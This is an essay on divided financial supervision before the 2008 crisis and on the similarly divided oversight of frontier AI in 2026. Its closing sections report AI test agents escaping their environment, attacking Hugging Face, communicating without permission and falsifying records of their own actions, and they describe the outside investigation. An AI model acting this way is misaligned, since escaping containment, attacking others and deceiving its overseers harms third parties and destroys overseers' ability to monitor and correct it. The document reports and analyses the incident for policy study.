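Authority over Citigroup was divided, and the Federal Reserve also did its own part badly, leaving powers unused. In 2005 a review by other Federal Reserve banks concluded that the New York Fed's Citigroup team had "insufficient resources" for continuous supervision. That year OCC examiners complained that profit had taken precedence over risk management, but the Federal Reserve's own examination did not raise the same concerns. In 2006 the Federal Reserve improved Citigroup's rating to "satisfactory" and lifted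 a ban on new mergers. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the OCC later said that Citigroup's attention turned from controlling risk to expansion when the restraints were lifted.

### The warnings from 1994 to 2008

Officials might have missed the danger in the shared bet because the data did not exist, because each agency had only part of the data, or because they knew roughly what the bet was and thought it safe. The official warnings of the time support different explanations.

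In May 1994 GAO warned Congress that a few large dealers handled most privately negotiated derivatives and that the sudden failure of one could damage the others. It said the derivatives affiliates of securities firms and insurers had little or no federal supervision, and it asked Congress to put them under a federal regulator. Members introduced bills, but Congress passed none of them. In 1995 six large securities firms agreed to report voluntarily to the SEC and the CFTC, but insurers' affiliates, such as AIG Financial Products, stayed outside the arrangement. The best explanation for why no agency could see the whole risk in 1994 is that none could require these affiliates to report, so the data did not exist in any form a federal agency could use.

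GAO wrote to Congress again in October 2004, this time about the regulatory structure. It found that the agencies talked to one another but did not systematically pool what they knew to look for risks across the system. The options it presented included merging some agencies or giving one body charge of the largest and most complex groups. Congress left the structure as it was. This warning supports the second explanation, that the data was in pieces, and fits the table closely. GAO described the defect but did not identify the bet, which had not yet reached its full size.

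International supervisors asked the right question soon afterwards. In 2005 the Joint Forum, a body of banking, securities and insurance regulators, studied credit derivatives and CDOs and asked whether "undue concentrations of risk" were developing. It called the credit risk "quite modest", found no evidence of "hidden concentrations", and noted that the bond insurers had spent heavily on expertise. It advised banks and other supervisors to understand the rating agencies' models and to check that sellers of protection could pay.

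This is the clearest case of officials judging a partial picture safe. Their judgement may have been fair at the time, since Citigroup, Merrill and UBS built up much of their exposure later. But they failed to repeat the exercise in 2006, when AIG was withdrawing and the banks were keeping more of the securities they created.

The New York Fed's warning of September 2005 was about paperwork for credit default swaps. Firms were transferring the swaps to new parties without telling the other side, and unsigned confirmations had piled up, so a firm might not be sure who owed it money. Timothy Geithner called in 14 major dealers and their American and foreign supervisors. The dealers promised to clear the backlog and cleared most of it within about a year. The 14 included Citigroup, Merrill and UBS, but not AIG.

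Legal records of these trades largely did not exist, or at least nobody could rely on them. But even accurate confirmations do not show how many firms have made the same bet. The New York Fed brought most of the relevant banks and supervisors together and got them to act without a new law, but on a narrower problem than the one that ruined some of the banks.

The guidance on complex structured finance began with the Enron scandal. In January 2003 a Senate subcommittee asked the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the SEC to issue joint guidance by June on deals that helped companies disguise their accounts. The agencies published a draft in 2004, which the industry attacked as too broad. They published a shorter draft in 2006 and a nine-page final statement in January 2007. The final statement left out ordinary mortgage-backed securities and CDOs because they were "familiar to participants in the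 financial markets" and had well-established track records.

Covering CDOs would probably have achieved less than the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission implies when it treats the exclusion as a missed opportunity. The guidance was meant to stop deception by clients, not to limit what a bank kept for itself, so including CDOs would not have obliged UBS to count its super-senior tranches. But the exclusion is strong evidence of what officials believed. They considered whether to cover these products and judged them well understood, two months before the Swiss commission asked UBS about its subprime exposure.

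Bankers thought the same. Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that even a large holding of top-rated mortgage bonds would never have "excited my attention". But the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had warned explicitly about the American mortgage market, and the Swiss authorities had worried about the growth of the big banks' balance sheets. The Swiss parliament's control committees (Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen) concluded that those authorities had been satisfied too quickly with their first findings and had not followed up their own criticisms.

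Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson published the Treasury's blueprint on March 31, 2008, two weeks after the sale of Bear Stearns. Work on it had begun the previous year. It proposed closing the OTS, merging the SEC with the CFTC, offering insurers a federal charter and eventually making the Federal Reserve responsible for the stability of the whole market. By the time it came out, Citigroup, Merrill and UBS had all disclosed huge losses on the same kind of tranche, so officials could no longer think such tranches were safe. Most of the blueprint's remedies concerned who should have authority over what, which supports the explanation that the data existed in pieces.

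It also proposed enlarging the President's Working Group to include the OCC, the FDIC and the OTS. The group's members would then have covered Citigroup, Merrill and AIG, which account for $153 billion of the table's $272 billion, but still not UBS or the bond insurers. Congress passed none of the main changes before AIG ran out of cash that September. In 2010 it created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, with a research office that could require financial firms to supply data and a nonvoting seat for a state insurance commissioner.

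## How far the gaps caused the crisis

Congress created the council in July 2010, six months before its own Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported. Six of the commission's ten members signed its main conclusions, three signed a joint dissent, and one dissented alone. The economist Ross Levine had published a fourth account in April 2010. The four accounts imply losses in somewhat different places, so one way to judge between them is to look at where the losses occurred.

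### Four accounts of the crisis

The commission's majority held that the crisis was avoidable. It found that more than 30 years of deregulation had opened gaps in the oversight of shadow banking and privately traded derivatives. But it also found that regulators had "ample power in many arenas" and could have asked for authority where they lacked it.

If the gaps between regulators were decisive, losses should have been worst where no agency had power, and closely supervised firms should have fared better. Losses should also have appeared at closely supervised firms if the decisive problem was that regulators did not use the powers they had. The majority's account makes both claims, so it fits losses almost anywhere and is hard to refute.

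Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), the three joint dissenters, thought the majority had described everything that went wrong without explaining which failures mattered. Their dissent, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, starts with a credit bubble. From the late 1990s, China, other developing countries and oil producers lent their surplus savings to the United States and Europe. Borrowing became cheap, and investors accepted less reward for taking risks. House prices rose, lenders made bad mortgages, and rating agencies called the resulting securities safe. Large firms then concentrated the same housing risk on their balance sheets, with too little capital and too much short-term funding. If this account is right, we would expect firms to have failed under every kind of regulator, in both the United States and Europe.

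Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, was the lone dissenter. In *Dissenting Statement* (2011), he argued that there would have been no crisis without American housing policy. In 1992 Congress told Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy more mortgages made to people on low and moderate incomes. The target began at 30 percent of their purchases and reached 56 percent by 2008. Wallison says they could meet it only by accepting weaker loans, while other programmes pushed banks and mortgage companies to compete for the same borrowers. If he is right, losses should have come mainly from loans that the government had encouraged, and countries without such a policy should have lost little on housing.

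Levine (2010), in *An Autopsy of the U.S. Financial System*, examined five American policies from 1996 to 2006:

- the use of credit ratings in regulation
- lower capital requirements for banks that bought credit default swaps
- the exemption of private derivatives from oversight
- the SEC's supervision of investment banks
- the lenient treatment of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

He argues that officials learned these policies were making the system fragile and kept them anyway. He says gaps and weak powers played only "a partial role". If he is right, we should find that many of the losses came from activities that the agencies had the power to restrict and that their own rules rewarded.

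### Where the losses appeared

Firms failed under nearly every American regulator. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC all supervised Wachovia, which still suffered a run that nearly destroyed it. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund regulated by the SEC, lost money on Lehman's debt and, on September 16, 2008, could no longer pay $1 a share. Investors took $300 billion out of similar funds within a week. These cases are evidence against the view that the crisis was caused mainly by firms that had escaped regulation.

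The quality of supervision may still have mattered. All five large investment banks failed, found a buyer or became bank holding companies in 2008, while most commercial banks survived. The comparison is unfair to the investment banks, because most commercial banks were small and did different business. But weak supervision can make failure more likely even if some firms fail without it, so Hennessey and colleagues infer too much when they conclude from failures under both regimes that the difference between the regimes was not essential.

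Their European evidence is stronger. Banks failed or needed rescue in Britain, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Spain and several other countries, some of which had stricter supervision than the United States. The borders between American agencies cannot explain those failures, but weak rules might, because European and American banks followed similar international capital standards. UBS and Citigroup had to hold almost no capital against much of what caused their heavy losses. Hennessey and colleagues accept this, and say the European failures lead them to rank international capital and liquidity standards higher among the causes.

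They also cite Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who calculated that differences in foreign capital flows explain about 31 percent of the variation in house price growth between countries. That is a large share for a single factor, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The calculation also covers only house prices, and a country can have a housing boom without a banking collapse.

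In *Testimony before the House Committee on Financial Services* (Thomas, 2011), one of the three dissenters called their ten causes "individually necessary and together sufficient". Taken literally, this supports much of the majority's case. If every cause was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the crisis, and regulators could have acted on several, for instance by requiring more capital or limiting overnight borrowing. A worldwide credit bubble may explain why so many firms were in danger at once, but it does not show that regulators were unable to reduce the danger.

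Wallison's case depends heavily on a count by Edward Pinto, a former chief credit officer of Fannie Mae. Pinto found 27 million subprime and other risky mortgages, about half of all American mortgages:

| Who held or guaranteed the loans in 2008 | Number | Unpaid debt |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 12 million | $1.8 trillion |
| Federal Housing Administration and other federal bodies | 5 million | $0.6 trillion |
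| Lenders under other government programmes | 2.2 million | $0.3 trillion |
| Private issuers and others | 7.8 million | $1.9 trillion |

The government's share is 71 percent of the loans but only 59 percent of the debt, because the private loans were larger. The count also includes any borrower with a credit score below 660, whatever the lender called the loan. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of American politics, objected that these definitions differ from those other analysts use. If many of the loans these definitions add were safer than ordinary subprime loans, counting them together exaggerates the government's share of the risk.

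The CDOs that hurt Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and AIG came from the private part of the market, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac helped to finance. According to figures from the commission's majority, quoted in The American Spectator's *Peter Wallison vs. FCIC*, the two companies bought 10.5 percent of private subprime securities in 2001, 40 percent in 2004 and 28 percent in 2008. Other investors bought most of these securities in each of those years. The Community Reinvestment Act, which Wallison also blames, covered insured banks and thrifts, but among the largest subprime lenders, non-banks made most of the loans.

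Housing policy probably made American losses larger, particularly for taxpayers, who had to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but Wallison has not shown that there would have been no crisis without it. He says that housing losses abroad were small even where bubbles were larger, which may be true of ordinary home loans in some countries. However, Ireland and Spain did not have American housing policy, and banks there still failed after property booms. Many of those banks' worst loans were to developers.

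Levine's account best fits where the losses occurred, but his evidence shows more clearly what officials could do than what they knew. The SEC created an official category of rating agency in 1975, and other regulators then wrote those agencies' ratings into their own rules. Issuers had to buy ratings regardless of their quality, and the agencies later sold issuers advice on how to obtain high ones. Regulators could have stopped relying on the ratings, but they could not simply have corrected them, because a 2006 Act barred the SEC from regulating the agencies' methods. So regulators lacked some authority even in one of Levine's own cases.

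Levine shows that the Federal Reserve had received warnings about credit default swaps by 2004 and did not change its capital policy. But he also quotes Alan Greenspan, its chairman, arguing in 2005 that swaps had moved risk from large banks to institutions with "far less leverage". Greenspan knew the market had grown and thought this made banks safer. Likewise, an SEC official told Congress in April 2007 that further supervision of the investment banks would be "duplicative and burdensome". These officials had heard warnings and did not believe them, which is a different failing from knowingly allowing a disaster.

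Levine says he offers no new data and cannot measure how much the capital policy added to banks' risk. The policy can explain only part of AIG's business, since AIG sold most of its swaps to European banks, which had their own regulators.

### The Federal Reserve's power over mortgages

The clearest example of unused authority is the Federal Reserve's power over unfair or deceptive mortgage practices, because no rival agency stood in its way. In 1994 Congress passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act, which set special rules for mortgages with very high interest or fees. In the same Act, Congress told the Federal Reserve to prohibit mortgage practices it found unfair or deceptive. This second power was much broader, because it was not limited to the most expensive loans and it reached independent mortgage companies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the Federal Reserve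 "the one entity empowered" to set prudent standards for mortgage lending.

In 2001 the Federal Reserve lowered the interest rate at which the special rules applied, but a lender could still avoid them by pricing its loans just below the new threshold. The Federal Reserve did not use its broader power to set general standards until July 2008, when it required lenders to check the income of borrowers taking higher-priced mortgages and consider whether they could repay. By then New Century had been bankrupt for 15 months, and the new rules took effect only in October 2009.

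Officials gave practical reasons for the delay. Greenspan said in 2007 that checking so many small lenders would have taken a huge effort and might have reduced the supply of useful subprime credit. Federal Reserve officials also argued that whether a practice was fair often depended on the details of the loan, so a general ban could stop good loans along with bad ones. The commission's majority put more blame on a widespread faith that markets would correct themselves.

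The cost of examinations was a fair reason not to send examiners to every mortgage company, but a much weaker reason not to write a rule, because the states and the Federal Trade Commission could have enforced one. A rule did risk stopping good loans, but a lender that doesn't check whether a borrower has an income can hardly know that a loan is good. The 2008 rules also suggest that the drafting problem could be solved.

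The dissenters' evidence strengthens the case for such a rule. Hennessey and colleagues found that lending standards had become so lax that lenders could make huge numbers of bad mortgages without breaking the law, so they did not count fraud among the essential causes. If most of the harmful lending was legal, stricter enforcement of existing law would have achieved little. The rules would have had to change, and only the Federal Reserve could change them for lenders of every kind.

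In *After the fall*, Cioffi also faults the Federal Reserve for refusing to use its powers, and argues that effective regulation at any one stage of mortgage securitization could have prevented or at least limited the damage. The safer claim is that it could have limited the damage. If a rule like the 2008 one had been issued in 2004, it would have reduced the supply of the worst subprime loans before Wall Street turned them into CDOs. It would have missed many risky loans with interest rates below its threshold, and it would not have stopped foreign savings from raising house prices. Even so, it might have prevented more damage than any rearrangement of the agencies, and it needed no new law.

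### Countries with different regulators

If the division of supervision was a main cause, countries with a single regulator should have done better. A few prominent cases give little support to that idea:

| Country | Who supervised finance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | One regulator for banks, securities firms and insurers, separate from the central bank | Run on Northern Rock in 2007; rescues of larger banks in 2008 |
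| Ireland | One regulator, within the central bank's organization | The state guaranteed the main banks in 2008 and later had to put money into them |
| Canada | A federal agency for banks; provincial agencies for securities | No bank failed, though the government bought insured mortgages from banks |
| Australia | One agency for the safety of banks and insurers, another for conduct and markets | No bank failed, though the government guaranteed deposits and bank borrowing |

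Northern Rock, a British bank and former building society, funded its long-term home loans mostly from markets instead of deposits. Investors stopped supplying that money in August 2007. In September, after news that the bank had asked for emergency support, depositors queued to withdraw their savings. Eichengreen and Dincer (2011), in *Who Should Supervise?*, call it the first British bank run in more than a century. They report that most observers blamed poor coordination between the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, a new agency that had taken over bank supervision from the Bank in 1997–98.

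Britain had combined banking, securities and insurance supervision in one Authority, but this created a new separation between the supervisor and the emergency lender. That separation probably slowed the rescue. It does not explain why Northern Rock was so fragile, because the Authority had full power over the bank and the bank's public accounts showed how it was funded. The Authority's 2008 review found serious faults in its supervision of the bank. The failure was mostly that the Authority did not use the powers it had. Britain later moved bank supervision back to the Bank of England.

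Ireland is even stronger evidence against the view that regulatory gaps were the main cause of the crisis. Its banks had a single regulator, and conventional property lending was enough to make them fail without a chain of shadow banks. Hennessey and colleagues make the same point about the bad loans in Britain and Spain.

Canada and Australia are harder to interpret. Canada divided supervision between the federal government and the provinces, but its largest securities dealers belonged to banks, so the federal agency could supervise the most important groups. Canada also limited banks' leverage and required insurance on mortgages with small down payments. Australia had a housing boom, but its banks held few American mortgage securities. Both countries also benefited from raw material exports. Four countries are too few to separate these influences, but they show that a single regulator did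 not guarantee safety and that a country could avoid a banking collapse without one.

### What larger comparisons found

In *The economic crisis*, Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn (2013) compared financial supervision across 102 countries. They measured how concentrated supervision was with a Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each agency's share of the work. A country with one agency scores 1, while a country with three equal agencies scores 3 × (1/3)², or one-third. They also used a separate index to measure the central bank's share of supervision, and scored how independent and accountable supervisors were.

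They found that countries with more unified supervision had less resilient economies in 2008 and 2009. More surprisingly, countries whose supervisors were more independent and accountable also had less resilient economies. The central bank's share of supervision made no significant difference.

The study does not show that unified supervision caused the damage. Bocconi University's *Financial Supervision and Central Banking*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports that better public regulation and freer financial markets also went with lower resilience. Good public regulation is unlikely to cause recessions. A likelier explanation is that rich, financially open countries tended to have both modern supervisors and greater exposure to the crisis, and that the statistical controls removed only part of this difference. The study also measures the resilience of the economy,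 which depends on trade and government spending as well as banks.

The two indexes are also hard to separate. According to an article on VoxEU, an economists' website, most countries with a unified supervisor gave the central bank no role in supervision, while most with separate supervisors had the central bank supervise banks. Comparing countries with one supervisor to countries with several therefore partly means comparing other agencies with central banks as bank supervisors.

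Eichengreen and Dincer instead studied who supervised the banks. They sorted up to 140 countries from 1998 to 2010 by whether their lead supervisor was the central bank, an independent agency or an agency under government control. An agency counted as independent if it had its own secure budget and did not belong to another public body.

One of their methods matched countries that had independent supervisors with similar countries that did not. Bad loans averaged 3.4 percent of GDP in the first group and 4.9 percent in the second. Matching reduced the gap from 5.5 percentage points to 1.5, so nearly three-quarters of the apparent advantage came from other differences between the countries. Some of those differences probably remain, since no study can match countries on everything that affects lending.

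The result for crises is weaker still. Over the whole period from 1998 to 2010, the type of supervisor was not significantly linked to banking crises. Countries with independent supervisors seemed to have fewer crises up to 2006, but Eichengreen and Dincer warn that this finding changes with the period and the method. Research published by the World Bank found the link between independent supervision and fewer bad loans less clear during crises than in normal times.

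The working paper found no clear effect on bank credit. The published version, *The Architecture and Governance of Financial Supervision* (Dinçer and Eichengreen, 2012), found that some measures of credit were lower where the supervisor was independent or was the central bank, so greater safety might come with less lending. This change between versions is another reason not to rely heavily on the estimates.

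Neither study measures the gaps themselves. A country with a single regulator can still exempt derivatives from that regulator's authority, just as the United States exempted them from the authority of several regulators. Still, the studies make it hard to argue that merging agencies would reliably have prevented the crisis.

### Whether one regulator would have acted differently

One way to isolate the effect of the gaps is to imagine that a single American agency had held all the existing regulatory powers in 2004. Its officials, like most officials at the time, would have thought top-rated mortgage securities were safe and trusted large firms to manage their own risks.

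| Failure | Type of authority | Would this agency have acted differently? |
|---|---|---|
| No general mortgage standards before 2008 | Unused | No. The Federal Reserve already had the power |
| Citigroup's liquidity puts | Unused, partly divided | Probably not. The OCC knew of them and thought them low-risk |
| Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings | Weak, and largely unused | Probably not. SEC staff saw the risk and did not press the firm |
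| AIG's swaps | Missing over the contracts, unused over the group | Probably not. Its supervisor rated the risk as low |
| AIG's securities lending | Unused, partly divided | Perhaps. It could have compared the lending unit with the swaps unit |
| The shared bet on super-senior tranches | Divided | Perhaps. It could have added up the positions |
| Countrywide's escape from two critical regulators | Chosen | Yes. Countrywide would have had nowhere to go |
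| Lehman's disorderly bankruptcy | Missing, though critics dispute this | Probably not, without a new law |

Lehman belongs in the table because regulators also lacked authority once the crisis had begun. No agency could take over a failing investment bank as the FDIC could take over a failing bank. The Federal Reserve could lend only against collateral, and its officials said Lehman did not have enough, though former Lehman executives disagreed. Barclays, the most likely buyer, needed either a shareholder vote or its British regulator's permission, and could get neither in time. Hennessey and colleagues conclude that American officials had no legal and workable way to save the firm. A single agency with the same powers would have faced the same problem.

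The only confident conclusion is about Countrywide, which changed regulators too late for the change to explain most of its bad loans. A single regulator could not have lost Washington Mutual's fees to a rival, but nobody knows how much difference that would have made.

The shared bet is the strongest case that the gaps mattered. Adding up the positions would have shown how many firms relied on the same bond insurers. Officials might still have believed the tranches were safe, as they did after the Joint Forum's 2005 study, but they could have seen that one insurer could not pay every firm if that belief was wrong. A single agency might therefore have questioned the hedges at UBS and Merrill Lynch and required more capital behind them. That could have reduced the losses, though the mortgages would have been just as bad.

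A single regulator might also have done worse. The CFTC's questions about derivatives, the OCC's scrutiny of Countrywide and the FDIC's pressure over Washington Mutual all came from agencies that took a stricter view than other regulators. If a single agency had adopted the prevailing view, officials who doubted that view would have had no agency of their own from which to object.

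## Who answers to whom when frontier AI is built, hosted and used

Frontier AI also has many authorities and no single regulator. As of December 2026, the developer that trains a model, the cloud provider that rents out computers to run it and the deployer that uses it answer mainly to different bodies, and those bodies differ between the European Union, the United States and Britain. A deployer such as a bank was already closely supervised before it used AI. Developers have binding duties in the European Union and some American states, but Britain has hardly any that apply specifically to their models.

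### Models and systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI models separately from the products built on them. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has sole charge of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act also covers developers based outside the EU that offer their models there, as the annotated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows.

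The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". In the Act, unlike in finance, this means the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society from a very capable model. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks and protect the model against theft. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

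The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a large-scale risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion of revenue could be fined up to $600 million. Developers can choose to sign a code of practice that explains how to meet the duties, which apply whether or not they sign.

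The European Commission could enforce these rules only from August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began. That month, it sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The AI Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

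National authorities supervise most AI systems, the products built on models. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act to give the AI Office sole authority over more of these systems, including most of those whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. If a bank builds its own agent on another firm's model, national authorities still supervise the agent. If the bank instead uses an agent made by the model's developer, the AI Office supervises the developer and national authorities supervise the bank's use of the agent.

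A national authority that suspects a fault in the ready-made agent has to ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If the AI Office investigates, it can enter the developer's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The Act's chapter on models gives the Office no such right of entry, so it has stronger powers to investigate a chatbot than to investigate the model inside the chatbot.

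The amendments also postponed the strictest rules for AI systems. Duties for "high-risk" uses, such as judging whether a person can repay a loan, will now begin on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028. Private firms' systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore introduce a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting the duties. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Act's transparency duties, which include telling customers that they are dealing with a machine, did begin in August 2026.

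### American states and the federal government

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. The main binding rules for developers come from the states, starting with California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

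Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation from a large developer. But SB 53 doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach, so the state largely judges a developer against its own plan.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. That department replaced the state's separate banking and insurance departments. Illinois also has a reporting law, SB 315.

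Congress could override all three laws but has not. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a clause in a defence bill that would have overridden state laws on AI risks, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the clause out. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so pre-emption is still up to Congress and the courts.

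The federal government can still act abruptly against a developer. According to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for "national security" reasons. No state AI law provides for such a strong measure. But the order apparently was not based on a published safety standard that Anthropic could have met in advance.

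The Commerce Department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, works in much the same way. Both can warn a developer about a danger they find, but neither has its own legal power to demand a model, order a fix or impose a fine. Developers can therefore decline testing they find inconvenient.

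Britain has no general AI statute, and its regulators apply existing law to the firms they already supervise. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covers how banks treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, covers banks' financial soundness. They replaced the single regulator that had failed to act on Northern Rock. The data protection regulator can investigate a developer over personal data, but not over a model's safety in general.

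### Cloud providers that serve banks

Financial regulators have gained some authority over cloud providers because many banks rent computers from the same few companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. That November, the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities named 19 technology suppliers as critical to finance under the act, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

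One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each critical supplier. It can demand information and inspect premises, but it can only recommend changes. If the supplier refuses to cooperate with an inquiry, the authority can charge it up to 1 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of refusal, for at most six months. For a supplier with $100 billion of annual revenue, that is at most about $2.7 million a day, or roughly $500 million over six months. The authority cannot impose this charge for rejecting a recommendation, but a national supervisor can then, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their contracts with the supplier.

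British regulators have had a comparable regime since January 2025, and theirs lets them give suppliers binding directions. But the Treasury must first designate the supplier as critical. Until it does, the regulators can influence a cloud provider mainly through the banks that use it.

An older and simpler US law, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, lets federal bank regulators examine certain services that an outside firm performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. This helps regulators find out what went wrong at a cloud provider, but it doesn't make them the provider's general supervisor, and they still direct their strongest orders to the bank.

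### A bank's customer-service agent

Suppose a bank builds a customer-service agent on a frontier model and runs it on rented cloud servers, and three things go wrong at different times. First, the developer updates the model, and the agent starts giving customers the wrong repayment dates for their loans. Next, the cloud service fails for a day, and both the agent and the bank's app stop working. Finally, the bank overcharges some customers and instructs the agent to tell them they cannot have refunds.

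| What went wrong | Where | Who can demand information | Who can order a fix | Who can impose a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fault | EU | AI Office, from the developer; bank supervisor, from the bank | Bank supervisor, at the bank; AI Office, only for a large-scale risk or a breach of the Act | AI Office, if the developer broke the Act |
| Model fault | United States | Bank regulators, from the bank and perhaps the developer; state attorneys general, from the developer | Bank regulators, at the bank; nobody as a matter of routine at the developer | A court, if the developer broke a state or consumer law |
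| Model fault | Britain | FCA and PRA, from the bank | FCA and PRA, at the bank; nobody as a matter of routine at the developer | FCA and PRA, if the bank's own controls failed |
| Cloud outage | EU | DORA overseer and network security authority, from the cloud provider | Network security authority; the DORA overseer can only recommend | Network security authority, for poor security; DORA overseer, for refusing to cooperate |
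| Cloud outage | United States | Bank regulators, from the bank and about the cloud services it uses | Bank regulators, mainly at the bank | Bank regulators, mainly on the bank |
| Cloud outage | Britain | Financial regulators, from a designated cloud provider; otherwise from the bank | The same regulators, with the same limit | The same regulators, who can restrict a designated provider's work for finance |
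| Misuse by the bank | All three | The bank's conduct regulator | The same regulator | The same regulator |

The bank's misuse is the easiest case because a call-centre script containing the same lie would break the same rules on treating customers fairly. For an American national bank, the OCC could demand the agent's instructions, order refunds and fine the bank. In Britain, the FCA could do the same. If the bank also let the agent decide who could borrow, the EU's high-risk duties would also apply, but not before December 2027.

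In the EU, regulators would have little trouble getting information about the cloud outage. But they might be unable to punish anyone, since a provider can take proper precautions and still fail. They would then examine whether the bank had a workable backup, because the law makes the bank responsible for continuing its service no matter who owns the computers.

The model fault leaves the widest gap. A bank supervisor can tell the bank to switch the agent off, but the bank cannot repair a model it doesn't control. The AI Office can question the developer, but wrong repayment dates at one bank are unlikely to count as a large-scale risk. If the same fault misled the customers of hundreds of banks, the AI Office would have a better case for treating it as one. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission or a state could sue if the developer had deceived its customers about the model.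 If the developer had made an honest mistake, the bank's only remedy would probably be under its contract.

The developer might also have made no mistake. A model that was accurate in every test could give wrong dates because the bank had supplied an outdated document. The bank's supervisor can get the document, and the AI Office can get the developer's test results, but neither authority will know whom to correct until someone compares the two.

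### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents built on those models left their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. No customer was using the agents, so there was no deployer whose regulator might have prevented the harm. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

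Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that American state law may not have required OpenAI to report this. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth requires all of the following:

- The model used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
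- This did not happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour.
- It showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. On August 26, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The agents had some small-scale success, in about 7 percent of the records METR assessed.

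This makes the deception requirement much easier to satisfy, though a catastrophic risk is still hard to prove. It also supports Arnold and Llerena's complaint that a developer may need an investigation to learn whether it must file a report, even though the report is supposed to prompt the investigation. Even if OpenAI did have to report, the states require little more than the date and a short summary.

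Europe's position is different but also disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident under the AI Act, but that developers may not have to report future ones. OpenAI told the AI Office about this incident. It filed no formal report on a later security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

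Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the test, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption should not apply to a model already on sale, but the Act's wording supports applying it to an unreleased one, such as one of the models in this test. This is awkward because developers may remove safeguards from their most capable models during this kind of test, as OpenAI did here.

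### Who investigated OpenAI

OpenAI investigated itself and invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI asked them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out what was missing. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack.

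METR had this unusually deep access only because OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI set the dates METR could cover, and it could remove non-public information from the published report. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR's remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to prevent another attack, or earlier incidents in training. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

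METR's staff also knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They admitted that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. A public inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back. There was also so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

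*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI published its account on the same day as the outside reports. METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

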